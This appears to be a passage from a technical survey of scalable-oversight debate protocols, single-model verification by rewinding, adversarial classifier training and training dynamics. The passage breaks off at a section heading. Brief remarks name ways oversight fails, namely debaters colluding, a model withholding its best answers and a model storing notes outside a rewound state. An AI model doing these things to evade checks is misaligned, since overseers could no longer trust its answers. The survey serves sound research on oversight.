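The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round to make up for B's smaller errors. Suppose ρ is 4 and B's estimate of a true claim is 0.4 too low. Then either at least one of its estimates for the sub-claims is wrong by 0.1 or more, or the estimates are inconsistent and B is penalised immediately. An error of 0.1 at four times the stakes carries the same penalty as the original error of 0.4. B's errors can therefore shrink only as fast as the stakes rise, so B gains nothing by postponing an honest estimate. The designer sets ρ in advance, and a true argument that is less stable than ρ allows may lose. The protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from false ones, so it errs towards rejecting them.

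Let d be the number of rounds and w the share of questions that A answers wrongly. The main theorem gives two bounds:

- An honest A that can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable argument gets an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any B.
- For every A, there is a B that holds A's average payoff to at most (1 − w)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The number η shrinks as B's computing power grows. When η is small enough, wrong answers lower A's payoff by more than A can gain by exploiting B's errors. If η is ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ and each player's payoff is within η of its best, A answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. In the proof, the 5ε allowance for errors consists of 2ε for questions where A lacks a suitable argument, ε for the limits of B's estimates, and 2ε for the players' distance from an exact equilibrium.

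This is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover leading. The second bound allows B to depend on A, and the proof fixes A before constructing B. The construction starts with a B that treats all answers to the sub-claims as equally likely, then improves B's estimates whenever A could tell them apart from the true answers. Nobody could run this construction, because it uses the true answers and would take exponential time, so it proves only that a fairly small B exists. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* suggests that an exponential-time construction is probably unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

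Even the existing B may be too large in practice. Its size is proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of sub-claims in each split and n is the length of the question. With ten sub-claims, three rounds, ρ = 4 and ε = 1%, this comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹ for each bit of the question. UK AISI asks whether a better proof could remove some of these factors.

The guarantee also covers A's average payoff over many questions, so the judge cannot use it to determine whether A is right about any particular one. But the designer knows what average payoff an honest A with stable arguments should get. If A's average falls well below that, training has not produced what she wanted.

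The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original theorem. It changed the definition of stability to limit errors in each sub-claim's overall probability, rather than in its probability given the answers to other sub-claims.

### Sampling the evidence

Li and colleagues keep the idea of stable arguments but obtain a guarantee for each individual question. Debater A splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each one. Debater B calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers, and A loses immediately if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, B picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. After d rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim.

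Suppose A says that a statistical assumption is justified, and the debaters have agreed that it is if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. A claims that 66 of them do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so A must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Without knowing which papers A misdescribed, B can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding one. If the debaters repeat this ten times, B has about a 95% chance of catching the lie.

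B's chances depend on how large a majority A claims:

| Papers A says support the claim | Lies needed if the claim is false | Chance that one sampled paper is a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

These chances apply when A tells as few lies as possible. If A claims a majority of 50 to 49, a single misdescribed paper would change the result, and B would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. If the designer sets the sensitivity limit at ρ = 4, A loses immediately, even if all 50 papers really support the claim. A needs to claim at least 66 papers to pass. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because human judgements are imprecise and a conclusion should not depend on one of them being exactly right.

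Their measure, fractional block sensitivity, extends this to rules other than majority voting. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing A's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. B gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, choosing the weights with the smallest total such that those in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. This total is the sensitivity. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block, so B gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9.

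B has a good chance of catching a lie. If A's conclusion is false, the sub-claims that A answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would correct the conclusion. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, while the weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ. B picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, so it picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same holds in every round, so A loses a debate of d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

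Suppose A supports its claim about each paper with 99 pieces of evidence and supports each of those with 99 more. At depth 3, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final sub-claims. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at every step, a false claim loses each debate with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Running the debate 191 times therefore catches a false claim with at least 95% probability, and each debate needs at most one human judgement.

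The designer has to limit the number of rounds as well as the sensitivity. When A splits the possible factors of a number into two ranges, the sensitivity is only 2, which passes the check. But after a thousand such splits, B's chance of having picked the false range every time is 2 to the power −1000. With a limit on rounds, the factoring argument fails because A runs out of rounds before the ranges are small enough to check.

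This protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, because an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. Many mathematical proofs fall outside this class, since one false step can invalidate the whole proof. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

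Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can obtain judgements but not inspect how people reach them. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step and the final sub-claims are all different. For any checking method that uses m judgements, there is another pattern of human judgements that reverses the correct answer but changes the method's chance of accepting the claim by at most m/ρᵈ. A method that is right 95% of the time under both patterns therefore needs at least 0.9ρᵈ judgements, which is 58 when ρ = 4 and the depth d = 3.

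The lower bound applies even if B is honest, sees the whole argument and can question A about anything. B's own predictions of what people would say also count towards it. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the questions put to actual people to one, but B then has to work through the whole argument, which in the example has 970,299 final sub-claims. To get below the bound, a protocol would need some other source of information about human judgement. Some classical proof systems use the internal code of the computation they verify, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement.

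### What each guarantee asks of training

Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is exactly true of an A that has a stable argument for the correct answer, because presenting that argument wins every debate, but it is only approximately true of B. In a single debate, a B that knew which paper A had misdescribed would do better to pick that paper than to choose at random. The claim about B makes sense when the debaters repeat the debate many times, because sampling then almost always catches a lie and B has little to gain from another strategy.

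| | A has to provide | Guarantee against a false claim | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Every step of the argument | An honest B beats every A | Each question |
| Prover-estimator debate | A stable split, one claim at a time | For each A, some B makes wrong answers costly | The average question |
| Fractional block sensitivity debate | A stable split, with an answer to every sub-claim | B's sampling rule catches every lying A with probability at least 1/ρᵈ | Each question |

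The last two guarantees differ in the order of "for each" and "some". In prover-estimator debate, B's strategy may have to change whenever A's does. If training updates both models equally often, A can win with arguments that B has not yet learned to estimate, and training then reinforces those arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore recommends several updates to B for each update to A, so that A always trains against something close to B's best response.

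Under the rules of Li and colleagues, B's strategy is a calculation that a programmer could write in advance. Only A learns, so training doesn't have to reach an equilibrium between two learners. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, though they report no experiments. The training signal may still be weak. At ρ = 4 and depth 3, a lying A can win up to 63 of every 64 debates, so the designer has to run many debates on each question or wait a long time for training to favour honesty.

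Doubly-efficient debate gives the clearest signal, since a false claim always loses to an honest B in the basic version. But B has to learn to recognise every kind of mistake that A might make, and A has to learn to write out very long arguments. This protocol is probably the best choice when the designer has plenty of computing power and the arguments are fairly short. For questions that depend on a large body of evidence, sampling looks more promising, because B has to do so little.

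All three protocols leave out difficulties that are likely to arise in real debates. UK AISI expects most arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, a debater may have to interpret the question before presenting any evidence, and a wrong interpretation makes all the evidence worthless. A debater could also make an argument look stable by presenting the same evidence many times. If the 66 supporting papers all analyse one dataset, a majority of papers is a poor guide to the truth, even if A describes each paper correctly. UK AISI lists recognising independent evidence as an open problem.

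The theorems also concern correct answers, so they guarantee nothing about what A says when a question is too hard for any available model to answer correctly. UK AISI would like a guarantee that A at least gives its honest best guess, and suggests that this might require less stability and computing power. It also says a debater might withhold its best answers so that training never reinforces them.

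In these results, a limited debater is one that can perform only so many steps of computation. AISI asks in its game theory agenda whether other models of bounded rationality, perhaps from behavioural economics, would lead to different equilibria. A language model can fail at easy tasks and succeed at much harder ones, so a limit on the number of steps may describe its limitations poorly. In the majority-vote example, a B that makes systematic mistakes in calculating probabilities could miss lies that the theorem shows it should catch, although a programmer could avoid this by writing the sampling rule herself.

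### Doing without the opponent

All of these guarantees against false claims require B to play well. If B colludes with A or has learned to play badly, a false claim can win. Two papers therefore examine whether a judge could check a single, possibly dishonest model. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs proofs that allow this for computations that call on human judgement. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work these proofs require of the judge.

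No such method can work for every computation, so Guan and colleagues assume that the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human judgements change. The model first fixes an answer for every judgement the computation uses. It then proves that these answers lead to the result it claims. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so the judge can expect to find a wrong one by checking a random sample whose size is proportional to 1/ε.

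This resembles B's sampling in the protocol of Li and colleagues, except that the judge samples from all the answers equally. In the example with 99 papers, she has a 17% chance of finding a lie with each check, compared with 26% if she samples only from the 66 papers that A says support the claim. At depth 3, with the same majority at every step, the chances fall to about 0.5% and 1.7%.

The judge must also stop the model from adapting its answers to her earlier questions. Guan and colleagues do this by rewinding. The judge saves the model's state after it has worked out its answers, asks one question, then restores the saved state before asking the next. That state contains no record of the earlier questions, so the model's replies cannot depend on them. The method fails if the model can store notes outside the saved state. Otherwise, a false result passes with probability at most ⅓, even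 if the model has unlimited computing power, and the judge can repeat the check to reduce this probability.

The judge has the same role as the verifier that chooses first in a prover-verifier game, so a model rewarded for acceptance does best by reporting the true result. It has no second model to collude with.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a small network in place of human judgement. The network was the judge in the first debate experiment and recognises digits from a few pixels. The largest computation consulted it about 67 million times, while the verifier consulted it about 76 times. The verifier had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. Checking the proof also took time, so the verifier was faster than running the computation only when the computation consulted the network more than about seven million times. For the largest computation, the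 verifier took an eighth of the time.

These savings require an explicit description, in advance, of the whole computation, including every point where it calls on human judgement. A designer has such a description for a program that applies the same classifier millions of times, but probably not for a question such as whether a statistical assumption is justified, where the debaters decide which evidence matters as they go along. Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't need the full description, only an agreed rule for combining the answers at each step, but it does require B to follow the rules.

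## Does adversarial training of classifiers minimise the intended error?

The designer of a classifier can write down the intended objective exactly, so it is easier to see where the training game differs from it than in debate, where nobody can score the objective directly.

### The problem and its substitute

Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters, x for an input with correct label y, and η for the attacker's change to that input, which can be no larger than some limit ε. Let error(θ, x + η, y) be 1 if the classifier gets the altered input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The intended objective is

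min over θ of E[ max over η of error(θ, x + η, y) ],

where E is the average over inputs. This is a zero-sum game in which the defender leads.

Gradient methods cannot solve this problem as it stands. The error stays flat at 0 or 1 and jumps only at the boundary between two classes, so its gradient gives neither player a direction to move in. Designers therefore use a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. In 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues put it in place of the error for both players:

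min over θ of E[ max over η of −log p(y | x + η) ].

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) write in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that many later methods started from this version. The attacker usually runs projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in several small steps that raise the loss and returns it to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. The defender then updates the classifier on the altered inputs. The game is still zero-sum, but the players now compete over cross-entropy instead of mistakes.

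### A bound that helps only one player

Cross-entropy works well in ordinary training, where there is no attacker, because lowering it lowers an upper bound on the error. If a classifier gets an input wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The average cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is therefore at least as large as the error rate. If the result of that division is 0.1, the classifier gets at most 10% of inputs wrong.

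However, raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who can choose between two changes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes. The first change leaves the correct label with a probability just above 1/1,000 and every other label with less. The classifier is still right, but the cross-entropy loss is about 6.9. The second change gives the correct label slightly less than half the probability and one wrong label slightly more than half. The classifier is now wrong, but the loss is only about 0.69. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first change, which doesn't cause an error.

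The substitution therefore fails the best-response test, because it reorders the attacker's options against a fixed classifier.

The same thing can happen with three classes. In another of Robey and colleagues' examples, a linear classifier gives the classes scores of −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ and picks the class with the highest score. For the input (0, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and 0, so it correctly picks the first class. The attacker can move the input a distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. At about (0.57, −0.43), cross-entropy is only 0.92, but the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class. Cross-entropy depends on how the correct class's score compares with all the other scores together, but a mistake requires only one other class to score higher.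 With two classes there is only one other score, so the mismatch disappears.

The surrogate still gives some guarantee on robustness, although Robey and colleagues conclude that it "voids all guarantees". The scaled cross-entropy is at least as large as the error for every change, so its maximum over all changes is at least as large as the maximum error. If the attacker finds the highest loss and the average is still low, the worst-case error must be low too. But the loss can also be high for a classifier that makes no mistakes, so training may produce a worse one. The attack is also a poor test of robustness, because in the example with 1,000 classes it would record no error on an input that a better attacker could make the classifier get wrong.

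### Different payoffs for the two players

Robey and colleagues solve this by giving the attacker a different payoff. For each wrong class, they define the margin as that class's score minus the correct class's score, so the classifier is wrong when any margin is positive. The attacker looks for the permitted change and wrong class that give the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the change causes a mistake. If it is not, no permitted change causes one, and all changes are equally good for the attacker in the intended game. A change that maximises the margin is therefore always a best response in the intended game too, and the margin has a gradient the attacker can follow.

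The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but on the inputs that this attacker produces:

min over θ of E[ −log p(y | x + η*) ], where η* gives the largest margin.

The game is now general-sum, because the players score the same altered input differently. Yet it can have the same solution as the intended zero-sum game when the cross-entropy game does not. Suppose a designer has to choose between classifiers F and G, and the attacker has two possible changes to a single input:

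| | Classifier F | Classifier G |
|---|---|---|
| After the first change | Right, loss 4.61 | Wrong, loss 1.20 |
| After the second change | Right, loss 0.67 | Right, loss 0.11 |
| Loss if the attacker maximises cross-entropy | 4.61 | 1.20 |
| Loss if the attacker maximises the margin | 0.67 | 1.20 |

The first change leaves F with a probability of 1% on the correct label and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others. The second leaves F with 51% on the correct label and 49% on one rival. F is never wrong, so the designer wants F. A defender facing the cross-entropy attacker chooses G, because G's loss of 1.20 is lower than F's loss of 4.61. The margin attacker picks the second change, where F is close to an error but still correct, so a defender facing that attacker chooses F.

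This solution corrects only the attacker's payoff. If F were 99% sure of the correct label after the second change, the margin attacker would return to the first, and the defender would again choose G. Ordinary cross-entropy training can go wrong in the same way, and its guarantees may be weaker under attack. Robey and colleagues cite two papers which claim that, for linear classifiers, minimising a convex surrogate need not minimise the error under attack, and a third that disputes this. They leave a theoretical analysis of their own method to future work.

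### Robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a mid-sized network, ResNet-18, in several ways, including TRADES and MART, two established variants of adversarial training. They then attacked each version with five methods, which could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The table gives each version's lowest accuracy across the five attacks, for the best checkpoint (a copy saved during training and chosen on separate data) and the last one.

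| Training method | Accuracy without attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD, 10 steps) | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| Margin attacker, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| Margin attacker, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

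The best checkpoints from the two methods differ little in robustness. The margin attacker helps mainly at the end of training, because it avoids robust overfitting. With the standard method, accuracy under attack on new images peaks soon after the designer first reduces the learning rate, then falls as training continues. Stopping early can give the designer most of the same benefit with less computation. The margin attacker has to search separately for each wrong class, which means nine searches per image here and 999 in a problem with 1,000 classes, where the mismatch can be largest.

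The margin attack is also useful for testing finished classifiers. On nine of the most robust published models, its estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and it took about a fifth of the time on average. But an older attack that targets particular wrong classes found at least as many mistakes on all nine, so good tests had already largely overcome the mismatch.

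Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the surrogate. Their experiment supports this, but other explanations are possible. The mismatch is present throughout training and affects both training images and new ones, so it does not by itself explain why accuracy on new images starts to fall after the learning rate drops. The margin attacker also searches in more directions, which might itself help. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) instead attributes the overfitting to features that an attacker can easily alter and that the network memorises after the learning rate drops. Meunier and colleagues found that overfitting seemed to shrink when they trained a mixture of several classifiers, though they said their experiments required too much computation to support firm conclusions.

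### Does the classifier game have an equilibrium?

In the min-max problem, the defender commits first, so a solution can exist without a Nash equilibrium. But if a pure equilibrium existed, a single classifier would be the best response to the attack that hurts it most, and further training on that attack would not change the classifier.

Whether such an equilibrium exists depends on whether the attacker is penalised for changing inputs. Suppose every input is a number. One class clusters around −2 and the other around 2, the two are equally common and have the same bell-shaped spread, and the attacker can shift any input by up to 1. Without a penalty, the attacker can shift each cluster by 1 towards zero, so that they are centred on −1 and 1. The best boundary is still 0, and neither player can gain by changing strategy.

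Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, call this equilibrium trivial because the attacker alters even inputs that it cannot push across the boundary. They prove that no pure equilibrium exists if the attacker incurs a small penalty for each input it alters. Such an attacker moves only inputs near the boundary, pushing them across it. This removes one class from a strip beside the boundary, so the defender gains by assigning the strip to the other class. After that change, the attacker's original alterations are no longer its best response.

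Pinot and colleagues also prove that, for any given classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better against such an attacker. To build one, they find the best attack on the first classifier, train a second to resist it, and choose between the two at random for each input. In their illustration, an attacker can make the first classifier misclassify eight points. Adversarial training reduces this to seven, and an even mixture reduces the average to 6.5, because most attacks then work only half the time.

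Meunier and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which both players can randomise. If the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the value of the game is the same whichever player commits first, and an approximate equilibrium exists. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender mixes a finite set of fixed classifiers. The result covers classification error but not ordinary cross-entropy, which is unbounded.

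The need for randomness also depends on which classifiers are available. In Meunier and colleagues' example with points at −1, 0 and 1, tossing a coin between two classifiers reduced the error under attack from 100% to 75%. A classifier that ignores the input and always predicts the class of the point at 0 is wrong only 50% of the time. If the defender uses this classifier and the attacker moves every point to 0, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the game has an equilibrium without randomness.

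Mixtures have a weaker record in experiments than in theory. Pinot and colleagues reported that a mixture with weights of 80% and 20% correctly classified 55% of CIFAR-10 images under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the attack in this test was too weak because it followed the gradient of the average loss.

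This can fail with just two classifiers. One answers "positive" if x₁ is above zero, and the other if x₂ is. The input is (0.9, 0.9), its correct label is positive, and the attacker can move it a distance of 1. Moving it to (−0.1, 0.9) fools the first classifier, so an even mixture of the two is wrong half the time. But following the gradient of the average loss moves the input along the diagonal to about (0.19, 0.19), where both classifiers are still right. The average cross-entropy is higher there (0.60) than at the harmful point (0.54), so the surrogate again leads the attacker to a harmless change.

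Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack goes through the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's accuracy. Under this attack, mixtures trained by Pinot and colleagues' method did worse than a single adversarially trained classifier on all five network designs in their main comparison. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the attack on the first classifier and the second classifier's response are both optimal.

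Mixing still gives some protection. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a mixture's error under attack is never higher than that of its worst member. More precisely, it is at most the weighted average of its members' errors, because the attacker must choose one change before knowing which classifier will be used. This guarantee is weak for Pinot and colleagues' mixture, which has an 80% chance of using a classifier that is right 42% of the time under attack. If the other classifier always fails under attack, the guaranteed accuracy is only 34%. Averaging the classifiers' scores instead of choosing one at random has no such guarantee, and can be worse than using any of them alone.

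A designer may also need a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that she can get one by drawing the random choices in advance and taking a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. The vote's error under attack is closely related to that of the original randomised classifier, and the number of classifiers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

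### An equilibrium that alternating training misses

Training can fail to find a robust pure equilibrium even when one exists. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Feature i averages μᵢ in the first class and −μᵢ in the second, and the features are independent within each class. The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε without penalty. If ε is at least |μᵢ|, the attacker can cancel or reverse the difference between the class averages, and Balcan and colleagues call the feature non-robust.

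Suppose a non-robust feature has μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and the players alternate exact best responses. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it by 0.02 against the label, so its average in the first class falls from 0.01 to −0.01. The defender then makes the weight negative or zero. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the feature the other way, its average rises to 0.03, and the defender makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough such features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

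In equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, which brings its average to zero in both classes. The feature is then useless, so the defender gives it no weight, and the attacker gains nothing from shifting it differently. Every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which gives no weight to non-robust features. The equilibrium attack is milder than the worst-case attack used in training.

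A designer can find this classifier by working out the attacker's reply in advance. For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst attack lowers y(w·x) by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The defender can put this into its own loss and minimise

E[ max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε Σ|wᵢ|) ] + (λ/2) Σwᵢ²,

where the last term is the penalty on large weights. A unit of weight on the feature above adds 0.01 to y(w·x) on average but costs 0.02 under attack, so the best weight is zero. This makes the defender a Stackelberg leader who anticipates the next attack, while alternating training responds only to the last one.

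Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 such features and one robust feature that matched the label 70% of the time. The classifier from alternating training was right on every unaltered input but had zero robust accuracy. The classifier trained in anticipation of the attack was right 70% of the time, with or without the attack.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with the anticipating method and 20% with the alternating one, which took five gradient steps between attacks. With one step between attacks, the two methods did about equally well. The alternating method's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. The defender did worse as it came closer to a full best response. Recomputing the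 attack after every step, as designers usually do with deep networks, may therefore avoid much of the problem. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* also cautions that such equilibrium results come from toy models and do not explain how practical adversarial training behaves.

### Was the worst case the goal?

The artificial data also show a conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack that better training cannot remove. Balcan and colleagues based the data on a 2019 model by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, in which one moderately reliable feature resists attack, while many weak features together reveal the label but are vulnerable. In the first class, the sum of the 2,000 weak features averages 20, with a standard deviation of only 0.45, so it almost never indicates the wrong class. An attacker who lowers each feature by 0.02 moves this average to −20.

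After the attack, the weak features of an input from the first class look just like those of an unaltered input from the second, so no classifier can use them to tell the two apart. Suppose they point to the second class while the robust feature points to the first. This happens for 30% of unaltered inputs from the second class and 70% of attacked inputs from the first. If the classifier sides with the weak features with probability q when the two disagree, and always goes along with them when they agree, then

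accuracy without attack = 0.7 + 0.3q
accuracy under attack ≤ 0.7(1 − q).

The same holds with the classes reversed. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy above 70% therefore lowers the maximum possible accuracy under attack by at least 2.3 points, so a classifier that is right on 85% of unaltered inputs can be right on at most 35% of attacked ones. This limit applies to every classifier, including randomised ones, however it is trained.

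Which classifier is better depends on how often attacks happen. The robust one is right 70% of the time, whether or not anyone attacks. The one that relies on the weak features is always right when nobody attacks, but only when nobody attacks, so it has the higher average accuracy if fewer than 30% of inputs come from an attacker. The min-max objective counts every input as if it came from an attacker.

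Real images show a similar trade-off. In Pinot and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy from 88% to 83% and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 42%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, adversarial training reduces total harm when more than about 11% of inputs are attacked. The threshold is lower if mistakes under attack do more harm than others, as they probably would in a self-driving car.

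Robey and colleagues suggest that the surrogate also partly causes this trade-off, but in their own results the trade-off remains with the margin attacker. As they increased the attacker's steps from 5 to 10 to 20, ordinary accuracy fell from 87.0% to 85.4% to 82.1%, while the lowest accuracy under attack rose from 41.4% to 44.3% to 45.3%. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) reports the same pattern for two sizes of network when he varies a setting that controls the balance between the two aims.

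A strong reply is that the attacker in the artificial data can reverse most of the evidence, whereas invisible changes to a photograph cannot. If ε were 0.005 in the artificial data, the weak evidence would still average 10 in the first class after the attack, and one classifier could be right on nearly every input with or without an attack. People can still recognise a photograph after changes too small to notice, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should be possible in principle. The conflict between accuracy and robustness on real images would then come from limits in the networks, the data or the training.

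There is some evidence that these limits can move. The most robust published model that Robey and colleagues tested classified 70.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, far above the roughly 45% they reached with ResNet-18. It came from a 2023 project that added images generated by diffusion models to adversarial training. The network was also much larger, so the comparison does not show how much the extra images helped.

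## Does training reach the equilibrium?

An equilibrium predicts how a trained model will behave only if training reaches it. Irving and colleagues listed this among the assumptions behind debate in 2018. Some version of gradient descent, such as self-play (in which copies of one model play both sides), has to find approximate Nash equilibria, and training has to be stable around them. Plain gradient steps fail to reach the equilibrium in one of the simplest zero-sum games.

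### Circling the equilibrium

Suppose one player picks a number x to lower the product xy, and the other picks y to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Each player repeatedly takes a step in the direction that helps it, with a step size of 0.1:

new x = x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1x

If the players start at x = 1 and y = 0, y rises because x is positive. Once y is positive, x falls, and when x becomes negative, y falls too. Every step is at a right angle to the line between the players' position and the equilibrium, so they circle the equilibrium while moving farther from it. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + 0.1²) = √1.01, so after 100 steps it has grown by about 64%.

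The running example of a debate has the same form. If A is honest with probability p and B checks with probability q, A's chance of winning is

0.675 + 0.8(p − 0.75)(q − 0.375).

A and B would therefore spiral away from their equilibrium in the same way, until one of the probabilities reached 0 or 1.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With a step size of 0.01, the players need about 1,000 steps to turn through the same angle, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by 5%. If they take turns, so that y responds to the latest x, they circle forever at roughly their starting distance.

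Either of two small changes to the update makes the players spiral inwards. In an extra-gradient update, each player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and then uses that slope to step from its original position. An optimistic update skips the trial step and uses twice the latest slope minus the previous one, which amounts to assuming that the opponent will keep moving as it just did.

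| Update, with a step size of 0.1 | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Taking turns | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extra-gradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 |

These figures are for players who know the slopes exactly, but anyone training a language model has to estimate them from samples. If every slope in the xy game has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, extra-gradient players end up moving around the equilibrium at a typical distance of about 1.4, however small their fixed step size. Smaller steps reduce the effect of the noise, but they weaken the pull towards the equilibrium just as much.

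A penalty for moving away from a reference point also stops the spiral. Language-model training often includes such a penalty to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. In the xy game, with a penalty of 0.05 times the square of each player's distance from its reference value, even simultaneous steps converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game. With reference values of x = 1 and y = 0, that equilibrium is at about x = 0.01 and y = 0.10.

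### Why averages behave better

In the simultaneous game, the players are 1.64 from the equilibrium after 100 steps, but their average position over those steps is only 0.26 from it, because points on opposite sides of the circle cancel. If the step size is set to 1/√T for a run of T steps, the final distance stays near 1.65 however long the run is, while the distance of the average is at most 2.65/√T, which is less than 0.03 for 10,000 steps.

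Averaging works when both players have low regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout, given what its opponent did. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two average regrets add up to

(the most A could win against B's average strategy) − (the least B could hold A to against A's average strategy).

At an equilibrium, this difference is zero. So if both players' average regrets shrink to zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, even if their current strategies never do.

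Averaging play over time doesn't bring every kind of training to the equilibrium. The best-response cycle in the running example goes through all four cells of the table, so A is honest half the time and B checks half the time, while the equilibrium rates are 75% and 37.5%. A wins 65% of these debates but would have won 70% by always being honest, so its average regret is 0.05. B's is 0.10, and neither shrinks however long they play. The linear classifiers that Balcan and colleagues trained with alternating best responses had a similar problem.

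A designer who trains neural networks can't easily use the average strategy, because averaging networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour. She would have to save many versions during training and pick one at random for each question. Most developers deploy a single late version, and if the game cycles, that version may be at its most deceptive.

### Local solutions and hard games

The guarantee about averages also assumes that blending two strategies blends their payoffs. This holds for probabilities in a table but not for the weights of a neural network. For these non-convex games, Jin and colleagues define a local solution, where the leader cannot gain from a small change once the follower makes a small adjustment in response. They show that, except in some degenerate cases, the stable end points of gradient descent ascent are these local solutions if the follower learns fast enough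 relative to the leader.

A local solution may be far from the one the designer wants. For example, two debaters might settle into arguing about tone because no small change to either one would make it start checking evidence. Even local solutions can be hard to find. Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding an approximate local solution is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game when the players' choices must satisfy a joint constraint.

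In general-sum games, players with low regret reach something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a referee draws a pair of moves at random, using probabilities both players know, and privately tells each player its move. The probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player would do better by committing to a fixed move before hearing from the referee. They form a correlated equilibrium if neither would do better by disobeying after hearing its move. Low external regret, the ordinary kind, leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. To reach a correlated equilibrium, players need low internal regret, which measures what a player would have gained by replacing one particular move with another every time it played that move.

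### Too many moves to list

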